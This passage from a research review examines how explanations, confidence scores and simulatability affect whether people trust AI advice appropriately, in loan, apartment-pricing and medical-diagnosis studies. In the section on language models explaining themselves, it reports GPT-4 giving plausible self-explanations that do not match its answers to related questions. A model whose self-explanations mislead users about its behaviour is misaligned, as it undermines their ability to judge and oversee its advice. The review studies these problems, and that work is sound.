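Researchers could easily test this account directly. They could tell some patients that a skin cancer algorithm measures only a mole's diameter, tell others that it compares the mole with thousands of examples, and give a third group no explanation, while keeping the algorithm's stated accuracy the same. If the account is right, patients given the first explanation should be less willing to use the algorithm than those given none, however well they understand the explanation.

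The account does not explain why people who know less about AI are more willing to use it for some tasks and less willing for others. It also cannot separate the effect of the simple model at Tapestry from the effect of colleagues having worked on the other model.

### More willing is not better calibrated

Most of these studies test whether people will use an algorithm, and several treat more use as the goal. Boston University suggests that rules requiring companies to explain algorithms' decisions could encourage patients to use medical AI. This would be good for patients if the AI is better than their doctors. But the diagrams didn't show how often the algorithm was right, and a company selling an inaccurate app could use the same ones.

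The weight-guessing task illustrates the harm this can do. The woman's typical error is 20 pounds, and her errors are independent of the algorithm's. Suppose that half the algorithms she uses have a typical error of 10 pounds and the other half 30 pounds. She cannot tell them apart, so she gives every algorithm's estimate a weight of 0.45. A reassuring explanation then raises that weight to 0.60.

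| Algorithm's typical error | Best weight | Her error at 0.45 | Her error at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lb | 0.80 | 11.9 lb | 10.0 lb |
| 30 lb | 0.31 | 17.4 lb | 19.7 lb |

The explanation makes her estimates more accurate when the algorithm is good and less accurate when it is poor. Across both, her average squared error rises from about 222 to 244. To improve her estimates reliably, an explanation would have to increase the weight she gives good algorithms by more than it increases the weight she gives poor ones.

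Testing for this requires varying both the quality of the advice and how much people know about the process. Haubitz and colleagues tested only optimal advice and suggest studying imperfect advice in future research. The American Marketing Association warns in *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) that presenting AI as magic may lead consumers to overestimate it. That is plausible, but in Tully and colleagues' fifth study, the people who found AI most magical did not think it especially capable. Their willingness to use it seems to have had little to do with how good they thought it was. This is a different failure of calibration from overestimating AI, and facts about accuracy might not correct it.

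In their third experiment, Bogert and colleagues varied the quality of advice, but not what people knew about the algorithm. For half the photographs, the advice was twice the correct number. Participants gave this bad advice less weight than good advice, by about 0.11 when it came from the crowd and 0.14 when it came from the algorithm. They could often have spotted the error themselves, for example when the advice was 30 for a photograph of 15 people. On hard photographs, where participants relied on advice most, the difference in weight between good and bad advice shrank by about 0.15, which is enough to eliminate it.

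## Whether people can predict what a model will do

If participants in the experiments by Bogert and colleagues had known where the algorithm tended to go wrong, its bad advice on hard photographs might have misled them less. This kind of knowledge is measured by simulatability, which is how accurately a person can predict a model's output on a new input. Simulatability tests objective understanding, which most of the explanation studies described so far did not measure. Such knowledge seems to matter in practice. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), which also uses the term "theory of machine", cites earlier work in which teams tended to perform better when people perceived their AI partner more accurately.

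In a typical test, a participant studies some of a model's past outputs, with or without explanations, and then predicts its outputs for new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call this forward simulation. They also test counterfactual simulation, in which the participant sees the model's output for one input and predicts how the model would respond to a changed version of that input. For example, she might learn that the credit model approved an applicant earning $70,000, and then predict its decision if he had missed two payments.

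### Why a score needs a baseline

Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, called the ability to predict a model's behavior a "theory of AI's mind". They tested it with Vicki, a model that answers questions about pictures. In one experiment, 88 people predicted whether Vicki would answer correctly, covering 1,000 pairs of a picture and a question in total. Their predictions were right 59.9% of the time. Vicki answered 61.5% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been more accurate.

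It is possible to work out where the participants went wrong, because the researchers also report that they predicted success 75.5% of the time. Let a be the share of Vicki's successes that participants predicted, and b the share of its failures. Then

0.615a + 0.385b = 0.599 (correct predictions)

0.615a + 0.385(1 − b) = 0.755 (predictions of success)

which gives a = 0.79 and b = 0.30.

| Per 1,000 predictions | Successes predicted (of 615) | Failures predicted (of 385) | Total correct |
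|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicting success | 615 | 0 | 615 |
| Participants | 484 | 115 | 599 |

Participants had some ability to tell when Vicki would succeed, since they predicted success more often when it succeeded (79%) than when it failed (70%). But they missed most of the failures, when a user should reject the advice.

### Learning by practice

The researchers then tested whether people could learn to predict what Vicki would do. Each participant saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 different pictures. After each of the first 50 predictions, some participants found out what Vicki had done. Everyone made the last 50 without feedback. The two tasks were to predict whether Vicki would be right and to predict its exact answer from about 1,000 possibilities. In the second task, the pictures often had nothing to do with the question.

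| Task | Simple rule | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Vicki be right? | 58% (always yes) | 63% | 76% |
| What will Vicki answer? | 31% (its commonest answer to that question) | 21% | 51% |

Feedback raised accuracy on exact answers by 30 percentage points, but about 10 of those only raised people to the accuracy of the simple rule. A participant could gain that much by noticing that Vicki usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed. The other 20 points reflect subtler learning, such as recognizing that Vicki's counts depended on the rough layout of a scene.

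Easier practice did not lead to better predictions. Some participants trained on groups of 4 to 16 pictures for which Vicki had given the same answer. They guessed the shared answer 69% of the time in training, while those who trained on single pictures were right 49% of the time. When everyone was then tested on single pictures, participants who had trained on groups scored 42% and the others scored 51%. Spotting what a group of pictures had in common apparently did little to help people predict Vicki's answer for the next picture.

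*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) reports a fuller set of experiments with 280 people. Some saw a bar chart of Vicki's confidence in its five most likely answers, without the answers. Others saw heatmaps of the parts of the picture that had influenced Vicki most. Neither explanation made a significant difference to people's predictions, whether they saw it during practice, the test or both.

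The bar charts may have contained too little information. A neural network the researchers trained on the same five numbers predicted Vicki's failures only 61% of the time, barely better than always predicting success. Another network, given the question and one type of heatmap, reached 73%, below the 76% that people reached with feedback and no explanation. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see nonexistent patterns in the explanations.

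### Learning where a system fails

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied what makes a system's failures easy to learn. Participants, 25 in each condition, played a game in which objects of various shapes, sizes and colours moved along an assembly line. An AI called Marvin recommended whether to label each object defective. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and rejecting a recommendation earned nothing. Accepting therefore paid off on average only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time for that kind of object. The researchers decided at random which objects were defective, so participants could do well only by learning when Marvin failed.

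When Marvin failed on all small circles and nothing else, participants gradually learned to reject its advice about them. One worker learned to distrust it on small red circles, kept losing money on small blue ones, and realised only after several more mistakes that colour didn't matter. Participants did worse when the failures followed a more complicated rule and when objects had more features. Bansal and colleagues consider the effect of more features consistent with earlier findings by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues.

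People found inconsistent failures even harder to predict. When Marvin failed on 85% of the objects covered by the rule and never on others, people still improved with practice. When it also failed on 15% of the other objects, the share of people choosing the better option stayed close to 50%. This may be partly because people lost little by rejecting advice about those other objects. Accepting it now earned an average of only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents before.

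The results probably also overstate people's ability to learn. The researchers dropped the worst-performing quarter of workers to exclude careless ones, but that quarter may have included people who tried and failed.

The errors of real systems rarely follow such a simple pattern. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), people practised with an assistant that judged whether blood vessels in a video were stalled or flowing. Afterwards, 72% said they did not know, or were unsure whether they knew, what types of errors it made. The researchers had tuned some versions to make one type of error more often, but 21 of the 33 people who used those versions thought the assistant made as many errors on stalled vessels as on flowing ones.

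### Which explanations help

Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation in tests with 32 students. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers chose cases so that each model was right half the time. A student who predicted the true answer every time would therefore score 50%.

Only two results were clearly positive. LIME, which lists a few features of the input with weights showing how each affected the output, increased people's accuracy by 11 percentage points on the income data. Explanations that showed the most similar example the model had learned increased it by 10 points in counterfactual tests. But the researchers made 20 such comparisons, so they could expect one to appear significant by chance even if no explanation worked.

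An accurate explanation can fail to help people predict what a model will do. In one example, the model rated a film review with the phrase "a bittersweet film" as positive, and the explanation identified "bittersweet" as enough to produce that rating. Students then had to predict the rating for an edited review that began "a teary film". The explanation didn't help, because knowing that a word is enough to produce a rating doesn't let you predict the rating without that word.

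Students' ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to which ones helped them predict the model's output. They rated a combination of several methods among the best, but it did not clearly improve their predictions. Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that a student who rated an explanation highly was more likely to predict the model's next output correctly.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, criticised earlier designs in which people made the same predictions twice, first without explanations and then with them, because any improvement could come from practice. Their own study, with 1,150 participants across three tasks, assigned people to separate groups. Participants studied images with a model's classifications, and some also saw heatmaps. They then predicted the model's classifications of new images without any explanation. The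 table gives average accuracy over three rounds.

| Model's task | No explanation | Best of six heatmap methods |
|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62% | 82% |
| Two families of leaves | 75% | 85% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 60% | 60% |

The husky model relied on the background, such as snow, and a heatmap can make that obvious. Colin and colleagues think heatmaps failed for foxes because they show which part of an image the model used but not what about that part mattered. If a heatmap highlights a fox's ears, people still don't know whether the model used their shape or their width. The researchers also found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions looked similar in both classes.

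Researchers often test whether a heatmap is a faithful explanation by removing the highlighted pixels and measuring how much the model's output changes. The heatmaps that did best on this test were not the most useful to people, and may even have been slightly less useful. A faithful explanation can be hard to learn from, as a complete list of a model's parameters would be.

### When language models explain themselves

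A language model's explanation of one answer can mislead people about how it will answer a related question, even though ordinary sentences ought to be easier to use than heatmaps. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It said yes, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. Someone who believed this explanation would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to get there too, but it said that it is not.

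To measure how often this happens, the researchers used language models to write questions related to each explanation, and people judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied. For yes-or-no questions, GPT-4's answers matched these predictions 81% to 84% of the time, and those of GPT-3.5, an older model, matched 77% of the time. These figures exclude the roughly 40% of related questions for which people thought the explanation implied no answer.

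People also rated how plausible the explanations were. These ratings had almost no correlation (about 0.01) with how well the explanations predicted other answers. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at about 0.39, so careless rating cannot explain the result. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to give explanations people like may not make the models more predictable.

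Their study had no group that made predictions without explanations, so it could not show how much the explanations helped. Hong and Roth (2026) made this comparison in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answer to one question and asked them to predict its answer to a variation of that question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

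A two-point gain could easily be due to chance in a study of this size, but the increase in confidence is large. Explanations helped when they stated a principle that also applied to the new question. At other times they gave a persuasive but irrelevant detail. One volunteer read an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

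Some researchers save money by having another language model make the predictions instead of people. Hong and Roth did this too, and explanations improved accuracy by an average of about 31 percentage points for their weaker automated judge and 15 for their stronger one. But an automated judge matched the volunteers' yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time, so these gains are weak evidence of how much explanations help people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such judges can predict without using the explanation, presumably by working out the answer themselves. It also describes work by Limpijankit and colleagues (2025), who extended the test to longer generated text and found that explanations help more for tasks that depend on skill than on knowledge.

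### Predicting choices from stated probabilities

A user could ask a model to estimate how likely something is, instead of asking it to explain itself. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether that estimate predicts what the model then does. This is close to a test of Dennett's intentional stance, because it treats the model as a rational agent that acts on its beliefs.

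In one setting, models stated the probability that a patient had chronic kidney disease and made 13 yes-or-no decisions about the same patient. Some instructions described the same choice in different ways. One was to say yes if the probability was above 20%. Another counted a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm, and a third offered a bet that would win four points or lose one. All three have a break-even point of 20%, so a model that puts the probability at 30% should say yes each time.

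The strongest models came close to this ideal. For the best of them, the stated probability alone provided over 90% of the predictive power of all the model's other responses combined. Their choices also remained predictable when the setting was new, such as a party game about finding a hidden werewolf, or when the choice was described in a new way. Predictions for weaker models became much less accurate without examples from the same setting. These models also responded differently to equivalent instructions and often needed a higher probability to say yes when the choice was a bet.

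Smolin and Wilder made their predictions with a statistical model fitted to the language models' responses. They did not test people, who might also do well, since comparing a probability with a threshold is simple. A person would also need to ask for the model's probability in the same conversation as the response they want to predict, because the probability can depend on what the model has already written. In two models that Smolin and Wilder examined more closely, this earlier reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the stated probability for a given case.

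Even if she made predictions of this kind perfectly, she would not know from them whether to follow the model. A model that wrongly puts a healthy patient's risk at 30% is just as predictable as one that is right.

### Random mistakes or human expectations

Users must also decide which tasks to give a model, often after seeing it do only a few. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw its response to a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions covered 79 tasks in subjects including mathematics, literature and law.

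Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change people's estimates. Software could predict from the text which pairs would, so people were not revising their beliefs at random. But consistent reasoning can still be wrong. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user has one question of each kind. She correctly gives A only the arithmetic question, but she assumes B can do all three and gives it all of them. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses c points, she scores 1 with A and 2 − c with B. The more capable model therefore leaves her worse off whenever c is greater than 1.

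Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern among real language models. Larger models did better when mistakes did little harm, but the largest did worse when mistakes did serious harm, because people became overconfident in those models. This result comes from a model of how people generalise, not from observing people as they used language models.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested the explanation that people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for AI too. A teacher might believe, for example, that strong pupils fail an easy sum 2% of the time and weak pupils 30%. If she thinks a pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak, one failure reduces the probability that he is strong to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.30), or about 6%. But if a good AI fails 15% of all sums and a poor one 40%, however hard people find them, the same failure should reduce the probability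 that the AI is good only to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.40), or about 27%. If the teacher judges the AI as she would a pupil, she will give up on it too soon.

Their laboratory experiments showed this kind of distortion, which can lead people to make poor decisions about adopting AI. A field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice found something similar, according to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024). When the AI's answers were less like what users expected but no less informative, users still drew strong conclusions from them, and their trust and engagement fell. *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs* (Raux, 2024), a registered plan for a further experiment, predicts errors in both directions, including the use of AI for tasks at which it may do worse than humans.

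People's mistakes about what AI can do are therefore not mainly random. The best-supported explanation is that people expect the same tasks to be easy or hard for AI as for humans. This also fits an older finding that untrained users expected Vicki to do well at counting, which is easy for people but was hard for models of its kind.

Projection does not explain every error. When Hong and Roth changed an assumption behind a question, volunteers who were given no explanations predicted GPT-4's answer only 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Volunteers often assumed that the model would repeat its previous answer, a mistake about its consistency rather than its ability. The people who thought the blood-vessel assistant erred equally in both directions may just not have known whether one kind of error was more common.

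People are also often right to expect AI to struggle where they do. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) lists poor light, motion blur and partly hidden objects among the things that make image recognition difficult. People can often predict when a system will misclassify an image, but they don't foresee mistakes that no person would make.

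## Whether explanations produce calibrated trust

People may not foresee the mistakes that only a machine would make, but an explanation might help them notice one. A loan officer who reads that a model rejected an applicant because of the applicant's postcode can ask whether the postcode matters in that case. If explanations work this way, people will follow good advice, reject bad advice and make better decisions. But decisions can also improve just because explanations make people follow all advice, good or bad, more often.

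### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose the officer must say whether each applicant will repay a loan, after seeing a model's recommendation. Let p be the share of cases in which the model is right, r1 the share of its right recommendations that she follows, and r0 the share of its wrong recommendations that she follows. With only two possible answers, she is correct when she follows right advice or rejects wrong advice, so

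final accuracy = p·r1 + (1 − p)(1 − r0)

| | Right advice followed (r1) | Wrong advice followed (r0) | Accuracy if the model is right 75% of the time | Accuracy if it is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80% | 50% | 72.5% | 62% |
| More reliance on all advice | 90% | 60% | 77.5% | 60% |
| Better at telling good advice from bad | 90% | 40% | 82.5% | 72% |

Explanations that move her from the first row to the second make her follow both right and wrong advice 10 percentage points more often. With a model that is right 75% of the time, her accuracy rises by 5 points, but only because the model is usually right. Researchers who measured only her accuracy might wrongly conclude that she had learned when to trust it. For a group of applicants on whom the model is right 40% of the time, perhaps the self-employed, the same change lowers her accuracy by 2 points. If she had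 learned to tell good advice from bad, as in the third row, her accuracy would improve in both cases.

In general, her accuracy changes by p times the rise in r1 minus (1 − p) times the rise in r0. With the 75% model, an explanation can raise the rate at which she follows wrong advice (r0) by almost three times as much as the rate at which she follows right advice (r1) and still make her more accurate.

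The gap between r1 and r0 is a better guide to whether she can tell good advice from bad. It is 30 points in both of the first two rows, although she would score slightly better on some measures in the second because she now rejects half as much right advice. But part of the gap can come from an officer's own knowledge of loans. Suppose another officer is right 70% of the time by herself, whether or not the model is right. She keeps her answer when the model agrees with her and flips a coin when it disagrees. She will follow right advice in 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 85% of cases and wrong advice in 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%. The gap is 20 points, even though she has no idea when to change her mind. With the 75% model, she is right 72.5% of the time, the same as the first officer before the explanations.

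Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, avoid this problem by counting only cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's. They measure over-reliance as the share of wrong recommendations that people then switch to, and under-reliance as the share of right ones they reject. The officer with the coin would score 50% on both.

This method requires people to answer before they see the advice. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this kind of step-by-step design, but they calculated different measures. Answering first may change how people treat the advice, so the results may not apply to someone who sees the AI's answer straight away.

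### Seeing inside the model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people that tested what changes when people can see how a model works. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and adds up the results.

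Everyone saw the same eight features of each apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway, and the same predicted price. Only the presentation of the model varied. The model used either all eight features or just two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Some participants saw the weight the model gave each feature, while others saw the model as a black box. In the two-feature version, each bathroom added $350,000 to the price and each square foot added $1,000.

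In the first experiment, people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own price estimate. Those who could see the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. But they followed it no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box. On ordinary apartments, people would have been more accurate, on average, if they had adopted the model's price.

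The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it unreasonably high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see that figure had the information they needed to spot the problem, yet they stayed closer to the model's price than people who could not see it.

| Experiment | Participants | Did seeing a simple model make people follow it more on ordinary apartments? | Did seeing the model help people correct its price for the three-bathroom apartment? |
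|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 1,250 | No | No, it made them worse |
| 2. Prices typical of the whole US | 750 | No | No, it made them worse |
| 3. Own estimates first | 1,000 | No | No difference |
| 4. Without a warning | 397 | Not tested | No, it made them worse |
| 4. With a warning | 403 | Not tested | No difference |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message lowered their estimates, and those who could see the model no longer did significantly worse than those who could not. This supports the distraction explanation, although the message also meant that participants didn't have to notice the unusual combination themselves.

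The third experiment suggests another remedy. Participants priced all twelve apartments before they learned that there would be a model, and seeing its workings then did no harm. They may have noticed the unusual number of bathrooms while setting their own prices. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from comparing separate experiments. Participants in the third experiment also gave about the same weight to advice from the simple visible model as to advice from the complex black box. It made no difference whether the researchers called the source a model or a human expert. Logg and colleagues had found that such labels matter, but their participants had no chance to judge the quality of the advice.

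In a pilot for this experiment, people saw the model after estimating each apartment's price, so they could learn from it. Those who saw the simple model began to give first estimates close to predictions they had not yet seen, presumably because they had picked up how it priced bathrooms and floor area. Weight on advice misses this influence because it treats the first estimate as independent of the model. The influence may also make people less useful as a check on the model, since someone who has learned to price apartments as it does will tend to make the same mistakes.

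### Confidence scores instead of reasons

A system can also tell people how likely it is to be right, without giving reasons. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) compared this with giving explanations in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. In their first experiment, 72 people used census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from a model that was right about 84% of the time. Some also saw a confidence score, the number of times out of ten that the model was right about similar people.

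The scores led people to trust the model more in cases where it was more likely to be right. Lee and See call this resolution, and it appeared even when participants had to decide whether to hand a case over to the model without seeing its answer. The second experiment tested explanations of how each attribute, such as age or occupation, contributed to a prediction. The explanations had no perceivable effect on calibration.

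Researchers had some reason to expect explanations to calibrate people's trust. When a model's confidence is low, no attribute may stand out in the explanation, which could make people more cautious. But people have to notice this and work out what it means, whereas a confidence score shows the uncertainty directly.

Better-calibrated trust was not enough to make people's final decisions more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people also need knowledge that the model lacks. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time in half of all cases and 60% of the time in the other half. A person who always follows it will be right 77.5% of the time. She can use a confidence score to identify the uncertain cases, but if she is also right in only 60% of those, using her own judgment there won't improve her accuracy. If she is right in 75% of them, her overall accuracy rises to 85%.

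*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found a related problem with earlier evidence for explanations. In the studies it reviewed, people became more accurate when an AI explained its recommendations, but the AI alone was more accurate still. For example, people detected fake reviews with 51% accuracy alone and about 75% with an AI's help, while the AI alone reached 87%. When an AI is so much more accurate than people, almost anything that makes them defer to it will look like an improvement.

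Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. In every condition, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, which the researchers call complementary performance. But people shown explanations did not do significantly better than people shown only the AI's confidence. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, with little net effect.

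In a pilot study with beer reviews, highlighting the words that supported the AI's answer made people more likely to accept it when it was wrong. The effect was weaker when the AI also highlighted words that supported the opposite answer, perhaps because readers may miss a review's negative ending when only its cheerful opening is highlighted. In the main study, the AI explained both answers only when it was unsure, but this did not significantly improve accuracy.

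### Explained medical advice

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested explanations written by a language model. Each of 257 Chinese medical students read 15 cases and chose among five drugs, making 3,855 decisions in all. They divided 100 percentage points among the drugs to show how likely each was to be right, saw a recommendation from GPT-4o and then divided the points again. About half of the students received medical reasoning with the recommendations, and the others did not. GPT-4o was right 73.4% of the time, compared with 61.7% for the students on their own in an earlier test.

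| | Probability given to the right drug when the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 87.4% | 14.3% |
| Explanation | 93.7% | 9.4% |
| Difference | +6.3 points | −4.9 points |

Since the AI was usually right, explanations produced a net gain of 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 3.3 points.

An earlier draft, *AI Transparency Paradox*, reports different figures in its abstract and introduction, with a gain of 4.3 points when the AI was right and a loss of 4.6 when it was wrong. These would give a net gain of 1.9 points, but the introduction gives 3.2, which comes from another pair of estimates in the draft (a gain of 6.0 and a loss of 4.4). The draft's main results table already contained the current version's 6.3 and 4.9, which are the simple differences between the averages. Neither results table supports the 4.3 and 4.6, so those figures are best disregarded.

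Even the 3.3-point gain should be interpreted cautiously, because the average probability given to the right drug rewards certainty. A student who always put all 100 points on the AI's choice would have scored about 73% on this measure, more than the students did with explanations (71%) or without (68%). The instructions said that the AI was more than 70% accurate. A student who therefore put 70 points on its choice and divided the other 30 equally among the other drugs would have scored only 53%, even though she reported her uncertainty honestly.

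The researchers paid students by a rule that does not have this flaw. For each final answer, a student earned up to 2 yuan, minus a penalty based on the squared distance between her probabilities and the truth. If A is the probability she gave to the right drug and S is the sum of her five squared probabilities, the payment works out to

payment = 1 + 2A − S

Khanna and colleagues report S as a measure of confidence, ranging from 0.2, for someone who considers all five drugs equally likely, to 1, for someone who is certain. S averaged 0.877 without explanations and 0.912 with them, so the average payment can be calculated for each group.

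| | Average A | Average S | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students without explanations | 0.679 | 0.877 | 1.48 yuan |
| Students with explanations | 0.712 | 0.912 | 1.51 yuan |
| Always 100 points on the AI's choice | 0.733 | 1 | 1.47 yuan |
| Always 70 points on the AI's choice | 0.533 | 0.513 | 1.55 yuan |

Explanations therefore slightly improved the students' judgments. But students who received them still did worse than someone with no medical knowledge would have done just by knowing that the AI was right about 70% of the time. The students knew more but lost that advantage by being too sure of their answers, and explanations made them even more sure, including when the AI was wrong.

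Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate each student thought the AI was from how far she moved towards its choice. If she gave a drug 30% at first and 85% after the AI recommended it, she was treating the AI as 77% accurate. On average, students treated unexplained advice as 84% accurate when it was right and 76% accurate when it was wrong. With explanations, the figures were 88% and 79%. Students were somewhat better than chance at recognising right advice, but explanations barely changed the gap between right and wrong advice. They mainly raised trust in the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, much as in the second row of the loan officer's table.

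The pattern is clearest where the student and the AI disagreed. Explanations raised the final probability of the right drug by about 14 points when the student's first choice was wrong and the AI was right, and lowered it by about as much when the student's first choice was right and the AI was wrong.

Showing the AI's uncertainty did not solve the problem. Some students saw only the AI's first choice, while others saw its top two with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. Explanations of wrong advice lowered students' scores by 3.1 points in the first format and 6.6 in the second. The researchers conclude that a persuasive explanation turns expressed doubt into false certainty, but the difference between the two drops is small enough to be due to chance. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to its accuracy. When its confidence passed the threshold that the researchers propose for showing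 explanations, the AI was right 74.4% of the time, compared with 73.4% overall. The confidence scores in Zhang and colleagues' study had helped people partly because they closely matched how often the model was right.

Khanna and colleagues argue that hospitals should explain only the AI's more confident recommendations, or give explanations only to less competent doctors. They estimate gains of 4.4 and 4.7 points for these policies, compared with 3.3 for explaining everything. However, the higher figures appear to cover only the cases or doctors that would receive explanations, about half of the total under each policy. Averaged over all cases and doctors, both gains fall to about 2.3 points. In this experiment, explaining everything would have been better than either policy, despite the harm it did when the AI was wrong.

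Other medical studies differ on how much explanations help when the advice is right. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students, found that misleading explanations made diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy. A trial this small could easily miss a six-point gain, so the results may not conflict with those of Khanna and colleagues.

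Expertise may offer some protection against misplaced trust. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study of skin disease by researchers at MIT and elsewhere. Laypeople trusted a language model's explanations whether or not the explanations were correct, and found vague ones more convincing. Primary care clinicians were more likely to catch the AI's mistakes, and did best when they saw its prediction without an explanation. Part of this contrast may have arisen because the groups had different tasks. Laypeople judged whether a mole was cancerous, while clinicians had to list the diseases that could explain an image.

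In what appears to be an earlier account of the same study, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) report that both groups, including the clinicians, did worse with wrong advice if they saw it before making their own diagnosis.

### When explanations help

The wider evidence is mixed. Among the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five found that it did harm, and six found no clear effect. The interventions were not all explanations, and the count ignores effect sizes, but it gives little reason to expect explanations to calibrate trust by default.

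For an explanation to help someone judge a recommendation, it must tend to be more convincing when the recommendation is right. Khanna and colleagues assume in their model that GPT-4o's explanations are equally convincing either way. If so, a convincing explanation is no evidence that the advice is right, and a student who reads one should still think there is a 73.4% chance that it is. Suppose instead that 90% of right recommendations and 45% of wrong ones came with convincing explanations. The probability that a recommendation with a convincing explanation was right would then be

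(0.734 × 0.9) / (0.734 × 0.9 + 0.266 × 0.45) ≈ 85%

An unconvincing explanation would lower the probability to 33%, which is a good reason to look for another answer.

A system can create this difference by explaining its answer in a form that people can check. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer, and that this is hard in most tasks, whatever the explanation. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested a task where people can check the answer, finding the exit of a maze with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. A person can trace a proposed route with her finger and see whether it runs into a wall. Highlighting part of a mole doesn't let a patient check a diagnosis this way, because she still has to know what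 cancer looks like.

This may also explain why seeing the numbers did not help people price apartments. The numbers let participants check the model's arithmetic, which was correct. To see that the price was wrong, they had to ask whether a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment was worth $350,000, and the formula gave them no reason to.

People also have to make the effort to check. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested designs that made people think before relying on an AI, for instance by asking for their own decision first. These designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people liked them least. The third apartment experiment and the skin disease study also suggest that forming a judgment before seeing the AI's helps. But it is not enough by itself, since the students in Khanna and colleagues' study always gave their own probabilities first and explanations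 still misled them.

Srinivasan and Thomason adapted explanations to how much people trusted the AI at the time. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors made diagnoses, each working through 30 problems with a simulated assistant. After each problem, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the assistant. Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% at other times.

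The researchers then had the assistant give reasons for its answer when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Forced pauses also reduced over-reliance, but not under-reliance. The approach also worked with a real language model, but it depended on people reporting their trust after every problem. The researchers could not predict high or low trust accurately enough from behaviour alone.

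These explanations can help even if they are no more convincing when the assistant is right than when it is wrong. They lead people who distrust the assistant to follow more of its advice and people who trust it highly to follow less, which counters the mistake each is more likely to make at that moment. This makes sense when neither extreme is justified, as in these experiments, where the well-calibrated assistant was right 71% of the time and the doctors were right 74% of the time without it. If an assistant were right 99% of the time, giving people reasons to doubt it whenever they trusted it highly would mostly lead them to reject good advice.

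## Language models that show their reasoning

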